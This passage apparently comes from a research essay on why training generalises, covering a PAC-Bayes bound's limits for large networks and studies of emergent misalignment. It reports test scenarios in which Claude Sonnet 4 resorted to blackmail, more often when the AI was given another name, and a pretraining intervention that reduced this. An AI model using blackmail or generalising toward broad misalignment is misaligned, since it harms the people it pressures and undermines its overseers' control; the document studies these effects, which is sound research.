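√( [ KL(Q || P) + log(2√n/δ) ] / (2n) ).

With 10,000 prompts, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 500 nats, the excess is at most 0.16. At 20,000 nats, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A network with billions of weights can easily reach that divergence from a prior that was not designed for it. The theorem also covers only new prompts from the training distribution, but the failures described above occurred on other kinds of prompts.

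Predictions about prompts outside the training set depend on the assumption that training selects policies as P does, and nobody has a P that describes a large network. Experiments do suggest that networks favour some solutions over others. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that broad misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in one domain only, and is more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that stayed better aligned elsewhere with a similar or lower training loss. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's result, because their early checkpoints, which avoided the problem, came from before training had finished. Together, the results suggest that ordinary training can favour the harmful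 generalisation among solutions that fit the data about equally well.

A developer may be able to change this preference without writing it down. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, much of it from science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well, few of which resembled the test. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They do not fully understand why documents work better than the same content in chat form, and a usable prior over policies would have to account for differences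 of this kind.
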